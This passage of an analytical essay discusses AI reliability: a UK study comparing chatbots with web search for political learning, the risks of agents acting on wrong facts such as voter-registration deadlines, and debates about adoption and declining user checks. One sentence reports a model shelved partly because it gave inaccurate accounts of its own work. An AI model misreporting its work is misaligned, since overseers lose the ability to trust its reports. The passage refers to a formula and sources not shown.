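*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) cites several general surveys in which most people did not trust AI for medical care, legal advice or help with journalism. But in the paper's own survey of 2,499 UK adults, taken just after the July 2024 general election, 87% of those who had used a chatbot to research politics or current affairs in the preceding weeks considered the information accurate. This group made up about a third of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters. The researchers didn't see the answers these people had received, so the survey can't show whether their trust was misplaced.

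The same team, led by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran randomized trials with 2,858 UK residents to measure what people learn. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then used either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of these topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison.

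Doing research with either the chatbot or search raised people's belief in true statements relative to false ones, by 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. The increase was only 0.02 larger with the chatbot, and chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users. In a further trial with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter the user's existing views made no detectable difference.

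The main result is less precise than the paper's title suggests. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference between chatbots and search within 0.05 of zero as negligible. To establish equivalence, the whole 95% interval had to fall within that range, but it ran from −0.09 to 0.13. Compared with the average gain of 0.26, chatbots could have taught people anywhere from about 35% less than search to 50% more.

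The researchers studied GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024, and a Mistral model. They did not study the newest chatbots, which usually search the web. GPT-4o got most of SimpleQA's obscure questions wrong, but thousands of pages cover major political issues, and people who used models of that generation to research those issues became better informed on average.

In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, AISI concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. That is reasonable for general political knowledge, but the trials did not test whether people could rely on a chatbot for a polling date or a registration rule, where one wrong detail can keep someone from voting. Chatbots still got such details wrong in the October 2026 tests that NPR reported. Chatbots can therefore improve people's knowledge on average and still seriously harm a small number of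 them.

### Agents that act on their own mistakes

When a chatbot gives a wrong deadline, the user can still notice the mistake before acting. An agent that handles voter registration for the user may never show the date to anyone. If it has the deadline as 20 October when it is 5 October, it could schedule the form for the 15th and report that everything is in order. By the time the election office rejected the form, it would be too late to fix the error.

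The agent can also build on its first mistake. It might put the wrong date in the user's calendar, send it to relatives and save it in a file that another agent later treats as a source.

More capable agents can do more damage with the same false belief, because people give them access to payments, records and other systems. Rules that limit what an agent may do therefore help even if its error rate stays the same. An agent could check every deadline on an official page just before acting on it, and ask for approval before any step it can't undo. Approval helps only if the person checks the facts behind the request. Someone asked "Submit registration on 15 October?" may well click yes if the request doesn't include the deadline and its source.

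### Will unreliability slow adoption?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the Princeton reliability study, expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how organizations worked. They looked at about 50 uses of prediction software to make decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In their view, such failures make institutions cautious. Consistent with this, they later expressed doubt that agents will become reliable enough to do high-stakes work unsupervised.

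Some companies and courts are responding to the risk of wrong answers. AlgorithmWatch found that Google showed AI Overviews much less often for election questions than for non-political ones, and never for questions about polls. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model gave inaccurate accounts of its own work. UNC Law Library describes an American court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist.

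The court cases also show a weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Their examples are better evidence about software that organizations adopt formally than about tools that individuals start using on their own. A hospital has to choose and buy a sepsis tool, but a lawyer can open a chatbot without asking anyone. General-purpose assistants can therefore enter high-stakes work long before an institution has decided that they are reliable enough.

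Others worry that competition will lead companies to put unreliable systems in charge too early. Companies already have a commercial reason to make assistants answer questions they should decline. Google now shows AI Overviews for about half of all searches in Germany, according to netzpolitik.org, despite the errors that led to the lawsuits. This shows that companies will release fallible products to the public, but it is weaker evidence that they would let such products run a power grid, where the customer is an expert and an accident could end the business.

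People may also check answers less as errors become rarer. If a model is wrong 20% of the time and users catch 90% of its errors, 2% of all answers are wrong and go unnoticed. If a better model is wrong only 2% of the time but users catch just 10% of its errors, the figure is 1.8%, so users are hardly any safer even though the model makes a tenth as many errors.

This effect has a limit. Once the error rate falls below the old 2%, users who ask the same questions as before are better off even if they stop checking. But people who trust an assistant more are likely to use it for more decisions and riskier ones, which raises N and h in the formula.

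The evidence for this third view is only suggestive. Charlotin's count kept growing while the best models became more accurate, as we would expect if lawyers were checking less. But the count may also have grown because more lawyers are using AI, or because judges are looking harder for invented cases. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving professionals the same task with assistants of different accuracy, planting the same errors in each assistant's answers, and measuring what share of those errors the professionals catch after weeks of use.
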